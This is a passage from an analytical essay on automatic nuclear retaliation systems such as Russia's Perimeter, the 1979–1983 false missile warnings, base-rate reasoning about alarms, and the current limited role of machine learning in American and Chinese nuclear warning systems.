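Surikov gave the most specific denial, naming the two superiors who had accepted his design and saying that Akhromeev rejected it on the advice of General Varfolomei Korobushin. But the record of his interview comes from the interviewer's notes, not a tape, and Korobushin had told the same interviewer months earlier that the system existed. Burr and Savranskaya report that several of the officials said the military had deployed the automatic trigger, to be activated only in a crisis.

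Some of this disagreement may be about names. Hoffman uses "Dead Hand" for the abandoned version that would have operated without people and "Perimeter" for the one the Soviet Union built, while others use both names for the same system. An official who confirmed that the Dead Hand existed might have meant only the rockets.

*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* gives the clearest account of the original plan for Perimeter. Someone would activate the system early in a crisis, and the rockets would launch by themselves unless an order to stop arrived within a set time. The planners feared that the order to stop might not work, and they gave up the plan. The chapter concludes that, by all indications, the Soviet Union never deployed that version.

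This is probably right, but it rests on less evidence than the number of accounts suggests. The chapter relies heavily on Blair and on Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who had worked on the system. Yarynich was also an important source for Hoffman, so if he was mistaken or misleading on some point, several books would repeat the error.

The difference between the two versions may also be smaller than it sounds. If the officers in the globe have orders to launch whenever the checklist is complete, and have no other source of information, keeping them in the loop adds little protection unless one of them is willing to disobey.

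### What Russian officials say now

Sergei Karakayev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, confirmed in a 2011 newspaper interview that Perimeter existed and was on combat duty. He described it as a way of reaching launchers that had not received the order by other means, which is consistent with a reserve communications channel. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president, reminded Donald Trump of the Dead Hand during a quarrel on social media, but gave no details of how the system works. The day after this threat, Trump said he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move.

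According to Ryabikhin, a former Soviet air force officer, most of what people believe about Perimeter comes from rumours in the Western press. He repeats one of them, that its central software is based on artificial intelligence, but calls it unconfirmed. There is little reason to believe it, since hand-written rules are enough to check whether a communication line is dead and whether several sensors have passed a threshold.

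Foreign governments could watch a command rocket in a test, as the Americans did in 1984, but they can't see whether the system is switched on, how many sensors must agree, or what orders the duty officers have.

### The argument that it makes war less likely

Suppose Russia's radars show an attack and the president has ten minutes to decide. Without a backup, he must either fire on a warning that may be false or risk dying before he can respond. With Perimeter, he can switch the system on and wait. If the warning was false, nothing explodes and he switches it off. If it was real, the duty officers retaliate after his death.

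Yarynich approved of the system for a similar reason. "We remove unique responsibility from high politicians and the military," he says in History News Network's *Russians had an actual Doomsday Machine*. In *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, a study for RAND, Barrett suggests that Soviet generals needed to know about Perimeter more than anyone else, because if they were sure of retaliation, they might accept it as an alternative to attacking first or launching on warning. Barrett also cites a 1995 book by Blair for the view that a dead hand could be less dangerous than launch on warning, although Blair had called the system a doomsday machine two years earlier.

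The reasoning is sound, but Soviet history gives it little support. The Soviet Union adopted launch on warning as well as Perimeter, and Russia has kept both options. One likely reason is that Perimeter can send the order to fire after an attack but cannot protect the missiles. Surikov told his interviewer that well-informed Soviet leaders preferred to strike first because they did not trust their missiles and communications to survive an attack and respond effectively. In 2018 Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the missile forces, said that Perimeter was working but would have few missiles left to launch if the United States put intermediate-range missiles back in Europe and attacked first.

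A president who expects an attack to destroy most of his silo missiles has a reason to fire them early, even if he is sure that someone will fire those that survive. Perimeter probably does more to reassure a leader whose missiles are hidden at sea or on trucks in a forest.

### False triggers, secrecy and stopping

Perimeter's rule requires both explosions and a loss of contact, which rules out many accidents. Barrett names meteorites as a possible false trigger. About eight times a year, an asteroid explodes in the atmosphere with the energy of at least a kiloton. In October 1990, American satellites detected a possible nuclear explosion over the Pacific, and the Defense Department took several months to identify it as an asteroid.

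Russia covers about 3.4 per cent of the Earth's surface, so it should experience such an explosion roughly every four years. If the sensors react only within 100 kilometres of Moscow, the interval is about 2,000 years. Many of these explosions happen too high up to shake the ground. Perimeter would also have to be switched on while the links to the president were down. Meteorites are therefore a very small part of the danger.

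A real nuclear explosion set off by someone else is more worrying, because it could trip the sensors and cut the links at the same time, so the two conditions would no longer check each other. In Barrett's scenario, Russia has switched Perimeter on during a crisis with the United States, and two days later terrorists explode a nuclear weapon in Moscow. The official in the bunker has felt the blast and sees that every condition is satisfied. He has an hour in which he can launch, but he has no further information. A Chinese attack could produce the same readings.

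Overload or a cyberattack can also cut communications without any explosion. Perimeter's network is separate from the internet, but Barrett points out that someone could carry a virus into it on a removable drive, as happened to classified American systems in 2008. A loss of communications would meet one of the conditions for launch and leave the sensors as the main safeguard.

The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, and a secret threat cannot deter an enemy. Barrett recalls that the 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove* joked about this with its doomsday machine. If Perimeter was mainly meant to reassure Soviet generals, it could still do so in secret, but the Soviet Union lost the chance to discourage an American attack on its leadership. Perimeter's existence is now public, but its rules are still secret, so American commanders who jammed Russian communications in a conventional war might unknowingly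 meet one of its conditions.

Perimeter would be hardest to stop after a mistake when communications have failed, which is the situation it was built for. If the president is alive but the lines are down, its equipment registers a loss of contact, and he cannot call the bunker to cancel. The officers there could choose to wait for the lines to come back, whereas the abandoned automatic version would have waited only until its timer ran out. Once the command rockets are in the air, nobody can recall the missiles that respond to them.

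### Could Poseidon be part of Perimeter?

In January 2022, Thomas Siu suggested in *Proceedings*, the magazine of the US Naval Institute, that Poseidon could serve as an arm of Perimeter. This is conjecture, and no Russian official or document is known to have connected the two.

A modest version of the idea is quite plausible. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* says that submarines, and the relay stations that transmit to them, can probably receive the command rockets' signal. A submarine carrying Poseidons could then receive its order like any other, and its crew would fire the torpedoes. The submarine would need either an antenna near the surface during the hour or less that the rockets were broadcasting, or a surviving relay station to repeat the message.

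Combining Perimeter with Poseidon would be far more dangerous if Russia ever based the torpedoes on the seabed, because one machine could then pass on the order and another could carry it out, with no crew in between. For this to work, the cable or relay that carried the order to the torpedo would have to survive the attack.

Poseidon also needs Perimeter less than the silo missiles do, because it is so slow that it can wait several hours longer while surviving officers find out who attacked and whether the war is still going on.

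### Proposals for an American dead hand

In August 2019 the American nuclear strategists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed in the online journal War on the Rocks that the United States build its own dead hand. They argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles were leaving a president too little time to respond. Their proposed system, based on artificial intelligence and with responses decided in advance, would detect an attack, decide what to do and direct the nuclear forces.

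Lowther and McGiffin were worried about the time before impact, so their system would presumably have to act on warning, whereas Perimeter waits for an explosion. Waiting is what makes Perimeter defensible, because without it a false alarm from a radar could be enough to start a war.

Luke O'Brien argued in the same journal the following month that the idea should not be revived. Shanahan, then head of the Pentagon's artificial intelligence centre, said that he wanted AI almost everywhere in the military but not in nuclear command and control. The United States also has less to gain than the proposal implies. It always has missile submarines at sea, and these do not have to fire within minutes. They do need an order from someone with the authority to give it, and the country can protect its ability to give that order with airborne command posts, a line of succession and, if necessary, authority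 delegated to officers.

According to the Russian-language news outlet RTVI, the political scientist Nathan Orlando accepts in the journal *Survival* that the main attraction of an AI dead hand is certainty, because the strike would go ahead even if part of the command system failed. But he argues that AI performs badly in new situations, and that letting it make launch decisions would create a catastrophic risk without making nuclear powers any safer. He also thinks that an attacker who merely suspects automatic retaliation is less likely to attack. If so, a government could get much of the benefit without building such a system, by being vague about its plans.

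Even some enthusiasts for military AI do not support a dead hand. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026), who works at the conservative Heritage Foundation, wants American planners to use AI to predict how China would respond to an attack, but rejects giving AI authority over the decision to strike.

ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a conversation with former American officials Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire, presents an automated chain of command as something Russia needs and the United States does not. McGuire wants AI throughout American warning systems but insists that the decision to use nuclear weapons stay with the president.

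Russia needs an automatic retaliation system mainly to the extent that its leaders are unwilling to trust their officers. Its situation does differ from that of the United States. More than half of Russia's deployed missile warheads are on land, where an attack could destroy many of them quickly, and it inherited a command system whose leaders would not trust officers with advance authority to launch. But Russia could delegate authority to a few commanders, as American presidents did, or put more of its warheads on submarines.

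### North Korea's law

In September 2022 North Korea adopted a law on its nuclear forces that gives Kim Jong Un sole authority over their use. Under the law, if an attack endangers the system that commands them, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately", following a plan decided in advance. South Korea has openly prepared to strike the North's leadership in a war, so Kim has good reason to fear a decapitation strike. By publishing the threat, he avoided the Soviet mistake of keeping a deterrent secret.

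The law does not define "automatically". North Korea is not known to have anything like Perimeter's sensors and command rockets, and the word may mean that officers would carry out sealed orders. That would resemble the old American practice of delegating authority to use nuclear weapons, but it would fit poorly with Kim's sole control over the decision to use them.

The North Korean law sets a lower threshold for retaliation than Perimeter. Soviet planners required both nuclear explosions and silence from the leadership, whereas the law requires only an attack that endangers the command system, which a conventional missile could do. North Korea also has no early-warning satellites to show an officer whether a telephone line went dead because of an attack or a power cut.

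## False warnings of attack, 1979 to 1983

Between November 1979 and September 1983, American and Soviet warning systems repeatedly gave false warnings of nuclear attack. In the three best-known cases, a simulated attack appeared on live American screens, a faulty chip added false reports of missiles to routine American messages, and a Soviet satellite misidentified sunlight as rocket exhaust. Declassified documents show what American officers did almost minute by minute, but accounts of the Soviet case rely mainly on what a few retired officers said years later.

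### How American officers checked an alarm

Satellites and radars sent their data to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America. Its computers, inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, passed their results to three other command posts: the military command centre in the Pentagon, a reserve centre in Maryland, and the headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles. The satellites and one type of radar also sent data directly to all four posts, so officers could compare NORAD's results with what the sensors had detected.

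Officers could respond to a suspicious signal with three levels of conference call. Duty officers held the first among themselves. The second, a threat assessment conference, brought in senior commanders and started measures to protect bombers and command aircraft. The third would have brought in the president. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), based on an investigation by two senators, records 147 first-level calls about possible threats in the eighteen months to June 1980, or about one every four days. Only four alarms led to a second-level call, and none had ever led to a third.

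One of the four false warnings came on 3 October 1979. Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the president's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, joined the call at four in the morning. Odom told Brzezinski in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979) that a West Coast radar had reported "with high confidence" that a submarine's missile would land about 280 kilometres off Oregon. The radar had actually detected part of an old rocket falling out of orbit. The National Security Archive, a private research group that gets secret government documents released, quotes Odom in *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) as wondering how to use the "remaining four or five minutes".

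### November 1979: a test on live screens

In 1979 NORAD was testing software on the same computers it used for real warnings. Its officers had asked for a separate test computer but did not get the money for one. On 9 November, test data simulating an all-out Soviet attack got onto the live displays, which showed 1,400 missiles approaching, according to the National Security Archive.

Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) rejects that account because nobody could explain how the test data had reached the displays. NORAD's commander later admitted that his staff could not reproduce the failure.

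The attack looked convincing because the test's designers had meant it to look real, and because it appeared at several command posts at once. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained how officers recognized it as false in a memo to President Jimmy Carter, which Odom forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the satellites were working normally but had detected no launches. NORAD's screen showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, but the radars that should have been tracking them detected nothing.

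The deputy director for operations at the Pentagon centre called a threat assessment conference. Brown wrote that the conference rejected the warning less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts NORAD's assessment eight minutes after the data appeared. Either interval would have used up most of the time before missiles from a submarine near the coast could land.

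By then ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, though the president was not aboard. Smith describes a much larger response in *Test Control Flight keeps defense exercises from becoming reality*, an Air Force article written long afterwards, in which command centres notified the president, American nuclear forces began to prepare, and the Soviet Union responded in kind. Brown's memo is better evidence because he wrote it within two weeks and addressed it to Carter, who would have known whether anyone had called him. Brown reported that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated.

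The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to Carter that such an error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". In *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, Odom dismissed the complaint as the start of a propaganda campaign. It may have been, but an American false alarm could endanger the Soviet Union.

Brown assured Carter that new rules for connecting the test computer had "eliminated" any chance of a repeat. Four months later, NORAD's systems treated test data as real twice in two days. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes how a computer at a new radar site classed a simulated missile as real on 5 March. The next day, an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position. Staff recognised both errors immediately, partly because they knew tests were under way.

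### June 1980: a chip that wrote twos

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In May 1980 a 46-cent chip began to replace some of the zeros with twos at random. The chip was in the equipment that prepared the messages after the main computers had analysed the data, so NORAD's own screens showed no missiles.

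Brown gave Carter the details in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). On 28 May SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, too briefly for anyone to act. At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June it showed two missiles from submarines, then 200. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of an attack. In under two minutes SAC nevertheless ordered its bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines, because the bombers could be destroyed on the ground if it waited for certainty. Ten minutes later the Pentagon's display also showed 200 missiles, and then 220 more that had supposedly landed.

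According to Hart and Goldwater, officers at all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers changed in a way that made no military sense, and the displays at different posts showed different attacks. The Pentagon duty officer called a threat assessment conference mainly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the call automatically started preparations to launch an airborne command post in the Pacific, and the aircraft took off after NORAD's commander confirmed that there was no attack. The alert ended 33 minutes after the first false display.

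NORAD then installed a program to catch the error if it happened again. On 6 June, while staff were running the same equipment to look for the fault, the twos came back and the program failed to stop them. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) confirms that some bomber crews again started their engines. Brown told Carter that he considered the situation "very serious" and that repeated false alarms must not lead officers to ignore a real one.

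These nights may also explain a famous story in the memoirs of Robert Gates, who later became defence secretary. Gates wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then called back to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when Odom rang again to say that other sensors had detected nothing. Gates blamed an exercise tape, which would date the story to November 1979. But the hour fits 3 June 1980 better, and the faulty chip produced numbers like 2,200. Gates may have combined the two alarms.

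NORAD's lasting repairs were simple. It stopped using attack warnings to test its communication lines, gave its staff a screen showing what they were sending, and added an error-detecting code. The sender calculates a short number from each message and the receiver repeats the calculation, which almost always reveals a changed digit. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, found that the software had not sufficiently checked outgoing warnings. According to the report, the military also built a separate test centre for 16 million dollars.

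### September 1983: sunlight on clouds

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, the centre outside Moscow that controlled the Soviet Union's Oko warning satellites. A siren sounded and the computer reported that the United States had launched a missile, and soon after, four more. *The Algorithm and the Bomb* (Nazir and Imtiaz, 2026) recounts that the computer gave the warning its highest level of confidence. Petrov reported a malfunction to his superiors.

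The satellites had long, narrow orbits from which they viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle, which made a rocket's hot exhaust visible against black space instead of the bright Earth. That night, a few days after the equinox, the sun, a satellite and some high clouds lined up so that the clouds reflected sunlight into the sensor, and the software misidentified the bright spots as missiles.

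Petrov told the BBC thirty years later that the alarm had passed nearly thirty levels of checks. If the checks all used data from the same satellite, as seems likely, none could have corrected for the sunlight.

A missile would take half an hour to arrive, and Petrov had only the first few minutes to advise his superiors. He could not check the satellite warning against radar in that time, as the Americans had done, because Soviet radars could not detect a missile until it rose above their horizon, perhaps a quarter of an hour after launch. Until then, the radars would show nothing whether or not an attack was under way.

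Petrov therefore had to rely on what he knew. He thought the United States would start a nuclear war with hundreds of missiles, not five, and he did not trust the satellites, which were new. He later said he had been far from certain. The radars confirmed his judgement only later, when they detected no missiles.

Nazir and Imtiaz write that retaliation would have been "almost certain" in the political climate of 1983. That opinion is probably too strong. Petrov could not launch anything himself. His superiors, the general staff and the political leaders would all have had to accept a report of five missiles before any radar had detected them. The Soviet Union had prepared to launch on warning, but there is no evidence that its leaders would have launched on so little information.

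The danger was still considerable. Three weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people, and relations with the United States were very bad. Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, was gravely ill. If Petrov had confirmed the attack, his superiors, who knew less about the satellites than he did, would have had perhaps ten minutes to find the mistake.

### Was Moscow expecting an attack?

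How close the world came to war in 1983 also depends on what Soviet leaders feared. In November, NATO held Able Archer, an exercise in which its staff practised releasing nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union put some air units in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Nukewatch's *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets* quotes Leonard Perroots, an American intelligence officer, about photographs of fully armed Soviet fighters at an East German base.

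American intelligence agencies concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders did not believe war was imminent. In a secret review six years later, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board disagreed. According to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015), the board thought the United States might have unintentionally put relations on a "hair trigger". In 2020 the historian Simon Miles argued that the war scare was largely a myth.

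Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that some senior figures in Soviet intelligence, the military and the Politburo feared a Western first strike, to varying degrees. In 1984 President Ronald Reagan asked his ambassador in Moscow whether the fear was real or propaganda, and the National Security Archive suggests that it was both. This seems right, since real fear could be useful as propaganda, and a leader can fear an attack without being about to launch his own missiles.

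### RYAN: looking for signs of attack

In 1981 Andropov, who then ran the KGB, told his officers that their main objective was "not to miss" the enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike. The KGB called this effort RYAN, from the Russian words for nuclear missile attack. It used a computer model and reports from officers abroad.

According to the board's 1990 review, the model combined some 40,000 weighted pieces of military, economic and political data into a score for Soviet strength, with the United States fixed at 100. Soviet planners thought a score of 60 or 70 would be safe. They believed the United States might be tempted to attack if the score fell below 40, and the KGB was then to warn the leaders that it could not guarantee Soviet security. By 1984 the score had reportedly fallen to 45.

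Because the score measured relative weakness, it could drop if Soviet factories fell further behind American ones. The supposed risk of a surprise attack could then rise even if nobody in Washington was considering one. The 40,000 entries may have made the result look scientific, but people had chosen the weights and the danger line, partly based on the experience of the Second World War.

KGB headquarters in Moscow sent its officers abroad lists of signs of a coming attack to watch for and report, such as lights on late in government buildings, unusual movements by officials, and larger stocks of donated blood. It also told the London office to watch the price paid to blood donors, although British donors were unpaid. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, said that he and his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming but reported the signs because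 headquarters had asked for them. Headquarters took the reports as evidence and demanded more.

By the mid-1980s the KGB had a list of 292 signs of a possible attack. Suppose that each has a 5 per cent chance of appearing on any given day for some ordinary reason, such as officials working late on a budget. An average of about 15 signs will then appear each day in peacetime. An analyst who also learns that the other 277 are absent can see that nothing unusual is happening. But if officers report only the signs they find, the analyst receives about 15 warnings a day without being told how many signs were looked for and not found.

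It is unclear how much these reports changed the model's score, and RYAN never triggered an alert comparable to the American ones. Over time, though, it kept giving Soviet leaders reasons to think an attack was possible, and that belief can affect how people interpret a satellite alarm.

### How much one alarm proves

An alarm does not show by itself how likely an attack is. That also depends on how often attacks happen and how often the sensor is wrong, which statisticians call the base-rate problem. If p is the chance that an attack will begin today, d the chance that the sensor detects an attack, and f the chance that it gives a false alarm today, then

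P(attack, given an alarm) = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose there is a 1-in-10,000 chance of an attack each year, and a sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks but gives one false alarm a year. Over 10,000 years, it would give about 10,000 false alarms and one true alarm. Although the sensor misses very few attacks, only about one in 10,000 of its alarms would be true.

The table adds a second sensor of the same quality, whose errors have nothing to do with those of the first.

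| Situation | Chance of attack that day, before any alarm | After one alarm, before checking the second sensor | If the second sensor also alarms that day | If the second sensor works but stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 1 in 3.65 million | 1 in 10,000 | 3.5% | 1 in a million |
| Crisis | 1% | 78% | 99.9% | 3.5% |

Officers should almost certainly disbelieve an alarm from a warning system when tension is low, but an alarm from the same system is fairly convincing in a crisis. This helps to explain why the American alarms ended quickly. The physicist David Wright notes in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (2015) that low tension made officers sceptical in November 1979.

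The 78 per cent figure also assumes that, before the alarm, leaders put the chance of attack that day at 1 per cent. If they put it at 0.1 per cent, a single alarm raises it to only 27 per cent. Nobody can measure the true chance, so leaders would have to rely on estimates from their intelligence services. An effort like RYAN could make a false satellite alarm more dangerous by raising those estimates, even if the satellite were no less reliable.

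One false alarm a year is a modest assumption. The United States held four threat assessment conferences in the nine months from October 1979, all over false alarms. If we instead count every possible threat that duty officers discussed, about 98 a year, the chance that a given one was an attack falls to one in a million. Officers who dismissed such alarms all year would be right nearly every time, which could make it harder for them to recognise a real attack.

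### When two alarms have the same cause

A second sensor is valuable only if it fails for different reasons from the first. Suppose each sensor still gives one false alarm a year, but one in a hundred of these comes from a fault that sets off both. On an ordinary day, the chance that a double alarm meant an attack would then be about 0.8 per cent, compared with 3.5 per cent if the sensors failed independently. If one in ten false alarms had a shared cause, the chance would be about 0.1 per cent.

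Requiring the alarms to come closer together does not solve this, because a shared fault sets off both sensors at once. If all false alarms were independent, two would very rarely fall within the same ten minutes, and a double alarm in that time on an ordinary day would have about an 84 per cent chance of being a real attack. If one in every hundred false alarms comes from a shared fault, the chance falls back to about 1 per cent.

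In November 1979, several screens showed the same attack because they all received the same false data from NORAD, so they amounted to one alarm. The five missiles reported to Petrov were much weaker evidence than five separate detections would have been, because the reports came from one satellite looking at one set of clouds. The American officers had better evidence from satellites and radars, which detect different things and whose data could reach them without going through NORAD's computers.

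The order in which sensors respond can also help identify a false warning. In June 1978, a radar that should have been one of the last to detect an incoming missile gave an alarm when the earlier ones had not. Odom (1978) explained to Brzezinski in *Daily Report Item* that this made an attack very unlikely from the start.

Even when two kinds of sensor correctly agree that missiles are in flight, a warning can be wrong about where they will land. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired several missiles from submarines near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. The false warning arose because the computer's range of possible landing points for one of them included part of North America. The White House's *Daily Report Item* shows that officers established in five minutes that the missiles would land in Kamchatka.

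Wright points out that the 1979 alarm would have been much more serious if the radars had happened to detect unrelated launches, or if communications had been down. Leaders most need the second check during a crisis, but it is least dependable then because armies move and test more, which makes unrelated launches more likely, and may jam each other's signals.

### Normal accidents or working safeguards?

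The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will eventually have serious accidents however carefully people run them. He meant systems whose parts affect each other in ways nobody foresees and whose steps follow so quickly that people have little time to intervene. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan applied this theory to American nuclear forces, including the alarms of 1979 and 1980.

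The June 1980 false alarm is a good example of how adding safeguards can add ways for a system to go wrong. NORAD constantly sent messages to make sure that a real warning could get through. These messages looked like attack warnings, so when a cheap part failed, they became false warnings of attack. The conference that was supposed to end the confusion then led to an aircraft taking off.

Sagan also argues that the people in charge are reluctant to learn from such failures and prefer to blame a chip or a tape. Brown's word "eliminated" supports him, as does a White House memo in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1977–1980, Volume IV, National Security Policy*, whose writer scorned a proposed study of the warning system and predicted an "analysts' amusement park". Yet officials did spend money on the test centre and change the messages. GAO's *Tactical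 Warning and Attack Assessment System* reports that false events had still not stopped by 1985.

Hart and Goldwater took the opposite view. They wrote that "the total system worked properly", because people had recognized the machines' errors. On this view, false alarms are expected, and the system should be judged by how people respond to them. An opinion article in Warrior Maven calls claims of a near miss greatly exaggerated, since nobody convened the conference that would have brought in the president.

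That is a strong argument against the claim that the United States nearly launched its missiles in 1979 or 1980, but much weaker evidence that the system was safe. Even if one in ten threat assessment conferences led to war, the country would have had about a two-thirds chance of avoiding war in all four. The many alarms that duty officers dismissed at an earlier stage are somewhat better evidence, but they also came mostly in calm conditions.

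The GAO told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Bruce Blair thought that plans made in the late 1970s to launch missiles during an attack had weakened the older requirement to confirm the attack first. One weakness of Perrow's theory is that a system that has not yet had an accident can never disprove it.

On balance, the safeguards worked against isolated faults at times when almost nobody expected a war. Petrov's case is more troubling because the computer assigned very high confidence to its warning, the second check came late, and the Soviet government had spent two years looking for signs of attack.

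### Would a trained model have done better?

The warning systems of 1979 to 1983 followed written rules. Whether a machine-learning model would have avoided the same errors depends largely on the data it received.

An AI model that received only NORAD's processed data would probably have repeated the error of November 1979. There has never been an all-out nuclear attack, so developers would have to train the model on simulations. The false attack was also a simulation, so it might have matched the training examples almost perfectly. A model that also received the satellite and radar data could have detected that they conflicted with NORAD's processed data, but a one-line rule could have done the same.

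A better model at NORAD would have made no difference in June 1980, because the chip corrupted the messages after the computers had done their analysis. A model at SAC might well have detected the strange numbers, but an error-detecting code is a simpler way to do this, and engineers can calculate how often it will fail. Shanahan warns that errors could spread in the same way between linked AI systems, when one program's mistake becomes another's input.

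Machine learning might have helped most in 1983. With enough pictures of sunlit clouds, a model could learn to tell them from missile exhaust, probably better than a fixed brightness threshold. But the satellites were new, and the developers might have had no pictures taken with the sun at the angle that caused the false alarm. The model could then have made the same mistake with equal confidence.

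Its confidence could also mislead officers. Nazir and Imtiaz imagine an official who learns from a model that a launch is 94 per cent probable but cannot reconstruct why. If developers had trained the model on equal numbers of attacks and false alarms, that figure would be right only when the chance of an attack was already 50 per cent before the warning. On the ordinary day in the table, the real chance would be about 1 in 233,000. Developers can correct for this, but only by adding their own estimate of how likely an attack is.

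Petrov's best argument that the alarm was false was that five missiles made little sense as the start of a war, a judgment that did not depend on the satellite data. A model with some knowledge of strategy might be able to apply the same reasoning, but it could be wrong, because an enemy might begin with a few missiles aimed at the leadership.

The error in RYAN would have been the hardest for a trained model to correct. Officers in London reported what Moscow wanted to find, so a model trained on their reports would have learned the same bias, and more such reports would have increased its confidence.

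## Machine learning in nuclear warning and planning today

The United States is replacing most of its Cold War equipment for nuclear warning, command and communications, and the shift from analogue to digital systems makes it easier to add machine learning. Early-warning sensors already use simpler forms of AI, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command*. Most of the publicly described software sorts data for people or helps maintain equipment. There is no public evidence of a machine-learning program with the authority to declare an attack or order a launch.

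### What the United States uses and plans

The best-known example is Pathfinder, a NORAD program that combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into a single picture. Mishra and Reiner write that the data used to stay in separate systems, so nobody at NORAD could see all of it together. Their sensor count comes from a March 2021 news article and may be out of date. NORAD also watches for aircraft and cruise missiles, so a better overall picture does not necessarily improve warning of ballistic missiles.

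Newer projects try to sort the data as well as combine it. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether the object is likely to be a missile. In September 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, announced plans for software that would find connections analysts might miss between satellite, radar and intelligence data.

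US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the American nuclear forces, has spoken favourably of AI for several years. In October 2024 its commander, General Anthony Cotton, said AI would give the United States "decision advantage", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World* (2025). In March 2025 he told Congress that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", with a human in the loop. His successor, Admiral Richard Correll, has continued to promote AI. In written answers before his confirmation, published in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, he supported making the missile warning system more accurate by adding data from sensors not designed for that purpose. Salem, in *STRATCOM*, reports that he later listed AI and autonomous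 systems among the technologies the Pentagon was integrating as it modernised.

Mishra and Reiner think AI in NC3 is gaining momentum, and point out that the Pentagon's 2018 review of nuclear policy did not mention it directly. But Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who study military technology, told War on the Rocks (2026) in June that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat". The Pentagon was concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence, operations and office work, though it was still working on AI to protect NC3 from hackers. Hays similarly found no explicit American decision to use AI where people make critical choices in NC3. Scharre and Depp are probably right about priorities, since STRATCOM's statements mostly describe what it wants to do, though secret projects could be further along.

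Experts disagree about which uses are safe. The table compares Hays's ratings with those of Austin Long, a nuclear strategist at MIT, whose paper appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026).

| Job for the software | Public status | Long | Hays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting equipment failures | In use | Modest or negligible risk | Low risk |
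| Sorting satellite images for targeting | In use | No risky results so far | Not rated separately |
| Drafting new strike options | Proposed | Less risky, if planners also consider its effect on decisions | Medium risk |
| Rerouting orders around broken links | Proposed | Lower risk | Medium risk |
| Reassigning missiles to targets during a strike | Proposed | High risk | Medium risk, or high without senior review |
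| Advising a president in a crisis | Proposed | Risk rises as the software does more | High risk |

Hays worries that software that reroutes orders could accidentally bypass someone who needs to see them. The concern is reasonable because the fastest surviving path for a message may leave out an officer who would have questioned it.

Long's discussion of advice to the president shows how a modest tool could become powerful. American presidents now have a binder of reference material, known as the Black Book. Putting the same pages on a tablet would change little. The Pentagon could then add links to databases, software that predicts what the president is looking for, and finally software that recommends a course of action. Each step looks small, so officials would need to decide in advance where to stop.

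### What is known about China

Much less is publicly known about China. Its 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent warfare" was on the horizon, but did not describe any use of AI in the nuclear forces. The Pentagon has reported for years that China is building infrared satellites and large radars that would allow it to launch on warning. Its 2025 report said that an alert could reportedly reach a Chinese command centre within three to four minutes of an enemy launch. Warning that fast must rely heavily on software, but the software could use hand-written rules rather than machine learning, as it did in American satellites in the 1970s.

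Any larger role for AI in Chinese nuclear command is inferred. Hays writes that the United States must expect China and Russia to put increasingly sophisticated AI into their NC3 systems. This is a forecast, though a sensible assumption for planning. China may find it harder than the United States to train a warning model, because its first warning satellites are only about a decade old, whereas American ones have recorded launches since 1970. In November 2024 China publicly agreed with the United States that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons, which does not rule out using AI for warning.

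### How a trained model can fail

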